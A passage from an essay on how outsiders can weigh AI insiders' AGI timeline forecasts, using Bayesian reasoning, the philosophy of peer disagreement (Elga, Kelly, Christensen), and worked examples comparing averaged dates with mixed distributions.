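The second source of error disappears, which cuts the error variance from 31 to 25 for the strongest signal in the table and from 2,000 to 400 for the weakest. Revisions are therefore most useful when the private evidence is weak.

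A revision, though, conveys only what the insider has learned since the last forecast, so anything they knew before then remains hidden. Small inaccuracies also matter more when w is low. If w is 0.2, rounding the new date by one year shifts the recovered signal by five years. And most revisions respond at least partly to public news, as Hassabis's may have in 2026, so an outsider who has already accounted for that news would count it twice.

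An outsider can usually learn more when an insider's forecast moves against his known leaning than when it moves with it. Suppose an optimistic executive moves his forecast date earlier 95% of the time when his company's results are good and 60% of the time when they are bad, and otherwise moves it later. An earlier date has a Bayes factor of 95/60, or about 1.6, in favour of good results, which would raise a listener's confidence in good results from 50% to 61%. A later date has a Bayes factor of 40/5, or 8, in favour of bad results, which would raise the listener's confidence in bad results from 50% to 89%.

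A shift against an insider's leaning is more informative than a shift towards it if the insider puts a favourable gloss on whatever he sees. If an executive merely started from an early date and then interpreted and reported everything fairly, a listener could correct for his starting point, and a shift in either direction would be equally informative. The leaning that matters is the person's current one. Sutskever's announcement about scaling, for example, contradicted his old reputation but suited his new company.

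An outsider usually learns more from an insider's reasons than from the insider's dates. If the insider describes the evidence, the outsider doesn't have to guess the insider's prior and can disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose an outsider thinks, as Luis did, that mathematics is a special case. If the outsider hears only that Kim now gives a 72% chance of AGI by 2030, they could easily change their own forecast far too much. If Kim also says that mathematics changed her mind, the outsider can apply Luis's Bayes factor of 1.1 and hardly change their forecast.

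This may partly explain why METR's measurements influenced the AI Futures Project's forecasters much more than Amodei's long-standing forecast date had, although METR was also independent and its evidence was newer.

Reasons can mislead too, since insiders choose which ones to give. Some evidence is also hard to put into words. An engineer who has worked with an unreleased model for months may have a well-founded hunch based on hundreds of small observations, so the date she forecasts could reflect information that her stated reasons leave out.

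### Equally qualified people who disagree

In the cases so far, the listener has known less than the speaker. Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between "peers", two people who have the same evidence and who each have good reason to think the other is equally good at judging it. They ask how much each peer should change their opinion on learning that they disagree.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that two people who are equally reliable, as far as they know, should give each other's conclusions equal weight. Suppose two friends watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them decides that she is 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was the better judge, even though nobody had told them who won. Elga considers that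 absurd, so he thinks she should have stayed at 50% unless she had an earlier reason to trust herself more.

One objection to equal weight is that it would leave people without convictions, because intelligent and well-informed people disagree about nearly every difficult subject. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such subjects. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these related questions, and so has a reason to expect the other to be wrong about abortion.

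The same could be said of Amodei and LeCun, who disagree about language models in general as well as about dates. Each can say, without contradicting himself, that the other is brilliant but not a peer on this question. That reply doesn't help an outsider who has no view on language models.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving both peers' opinions equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose one person gives a claim 80% and a peer gives it 20%, and the evidence they share supports 20%. Equal weight moves both to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 30% but they misjudge it and say 70% and 90%, they settle on 80% and, by that rule, are perfectly reasonable. Kelly thinks people should take account of both the evidence and each other's opinions. The person who judged the evidence correctly should move somewhat,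 but less than the person who got it wrong.

This advice may be hard to follow, because someone who has misread the evidence can feel just as sure as someone who has read it correctly. Kelly accepts this but denies that it puts good and bad reasoning on the same footing. He thinks someone who has reasoned well usually has some grasp of having done so, though not enough to be certain. In his example, a mathematician finds a correct proof, but every colleague she shows it to rejects it. She should become less confident, but the proof is still very strong evidence and she shouldn't treat it as one opinion among many.

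In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen discusses what he calls Independence, the principle that people shouldn't rely on the disputed reasoning when they decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with them. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45, the friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other on the grounds that the answer is $43.

A variation on the same case seems to count against Independence. Suppose the first friend has worked out the bill on paper, checked it several ways with a calculator and got $43 every time, and the second claims to have done the same and always got $45. In the first friend's place, most people would stick with $43, apparently because they trust their own sums. Christensen suggests a reply that keeps the principle. Two people who check that carefully almost never get different answers, so one of them is probably joking,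 lying or confused. Each can rule this out for themselves much more easily than for the other, which gives them a reason to favor their own answer that doesn't depend on the sums.

By this standard, Amodei shouldn't discount Hassabis merely for underrating the feedback loop from coding, since that is what they disagree about. Amodei could reasonably discount him for not having seen Anthropic's data, and Hassabis could discount Amodei for not having seen Google's.

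Christensen's view also doesn't require averaging two people's confidence levels. A doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage should become more confident on learning that an equally good colleague is independently 96% sure, but averaging would make the doctor less confident. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose a family of alternative rules for such cases.

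*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes resolve disagreements between experts with a rule called "upco", which multiplies the experts' odds, much as Erin and Felix combined their test results. A layperson who starts at 50% and hears 80% from one expert and 30% from another would move to 63%, whereas the experts' average is 55%. But the rule double-counts any evidence the experts share, and if the first expert said 80% because of temperament, the rule would count that temperament as evidence.

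### Averaging, taking sides or widening the range

The dispute between Elga and Kelly matters less to an outsider than to the insiders, because Kelly agrees that someone who has only the opinions of equally good judges to go on should weight them equally. But an outsider can give forecast dates equal weight in two very different ways.

Suppose Tara and Umar work at different AI companies. Tara's forecast for AGI is a bell curve centred on 2028 and Umar's is centred on 2036, both with a standard deviation of 2 years. An outsider with no view of their own might treat the two dates as equally accurate measurements with unrelated errors. The best estimate is then the average, 2032, which is more precise than either forecast.

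The outsider might instead think that Tara and Umar have incompatible pictures of how AI develops, and that one of them is right. The outsider should then average their probabilities rather than their dates, which gives a distribution with peaks at 2028 and 2036.

| What the outsider assumes | Mean date | Standard deviation | Chance that AGI arrives within a year of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent readings, equally accurate | 2032 | 1.4 years | 52% |
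| Tara or Umar is right, with even odds | 2032 | 4.5 years | 6% |
| Tara is right, with 90% probability | 2028.8 | 3.1 years | 6% |

The first two rows have the same mean date but almost nothing else in common. Someone who looks only at the average date may become confident in a year that both insiders consider unlikely.

The size of the disagreement helps an outsider decide whether to average the forecasts. Two independent forecasts with typical errors of 2 years would be 8 or more years apart only about once in 200 times. So Tara and Umar are probably much less accurate than they think, or they disagree about something that averaging can't resolve. Either way, the outsider should widen the range. Averaging makes more sense when insiders give similar dates and have similar views of what drives progress, as with colleagues who differ by a year because they work on different projects.

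Asking more insiders helps less if they lean the same way, as people who chose to work at AI companies may, because averaging can't remove an error they share. Suppose the error in each insider's date has two independent parts, an individual one with a standard deviation of 5 years and a shared one with a standard deviation of 6 years. A single insider is then typically off by 7.8 years, and the average of 25 insiders by 6.1. An outsider would do better to add forecasts from people selected differently, such as the economists and superforecasters on the LEAP panel, although they may have leanings of their own.

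It makes sense to side with one insider over another when the first has nearly all of the second's evidence and more, and there is no reason to think they judge it worse. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI's next model can do should listen to the people testing it, not to a former employee or a rival. But an outsider who knows something relevant that the insider doesn't should adjust the insider's answer to account for it. Elga gives the example of a person who normally trusts the weather forecaster but has secretly seeded the clouds. The forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but this person should adopt the chance she would give if she knew about the seeding. An outsider who knows that regulators are about to delay a model, when the insider doesn't, should accept the insider's view of what the model can do but expect a later release date.

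For AGI itself, outsiders will seldom have such a clear reason to favor one insider. They can still weight the forecasts unequally, as in the last row of the table, if one insider has a better record on similar questions or has given reasons that held up. Elga's general principle is that these weights should reflect how likely each person seemed to be right before anyone considered the disputed question.

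The dispute between Amodei and LeCun is the clearest case for keeping two peaks in a forecast. If current methods can reach human-level AI, Amodei's date may be only a little too early. If they can't, the date depends on when someone finds a method that can, and little of what Anthropic's insiders know would help predict that. A date halfway between theirs would fit neither possibility well.
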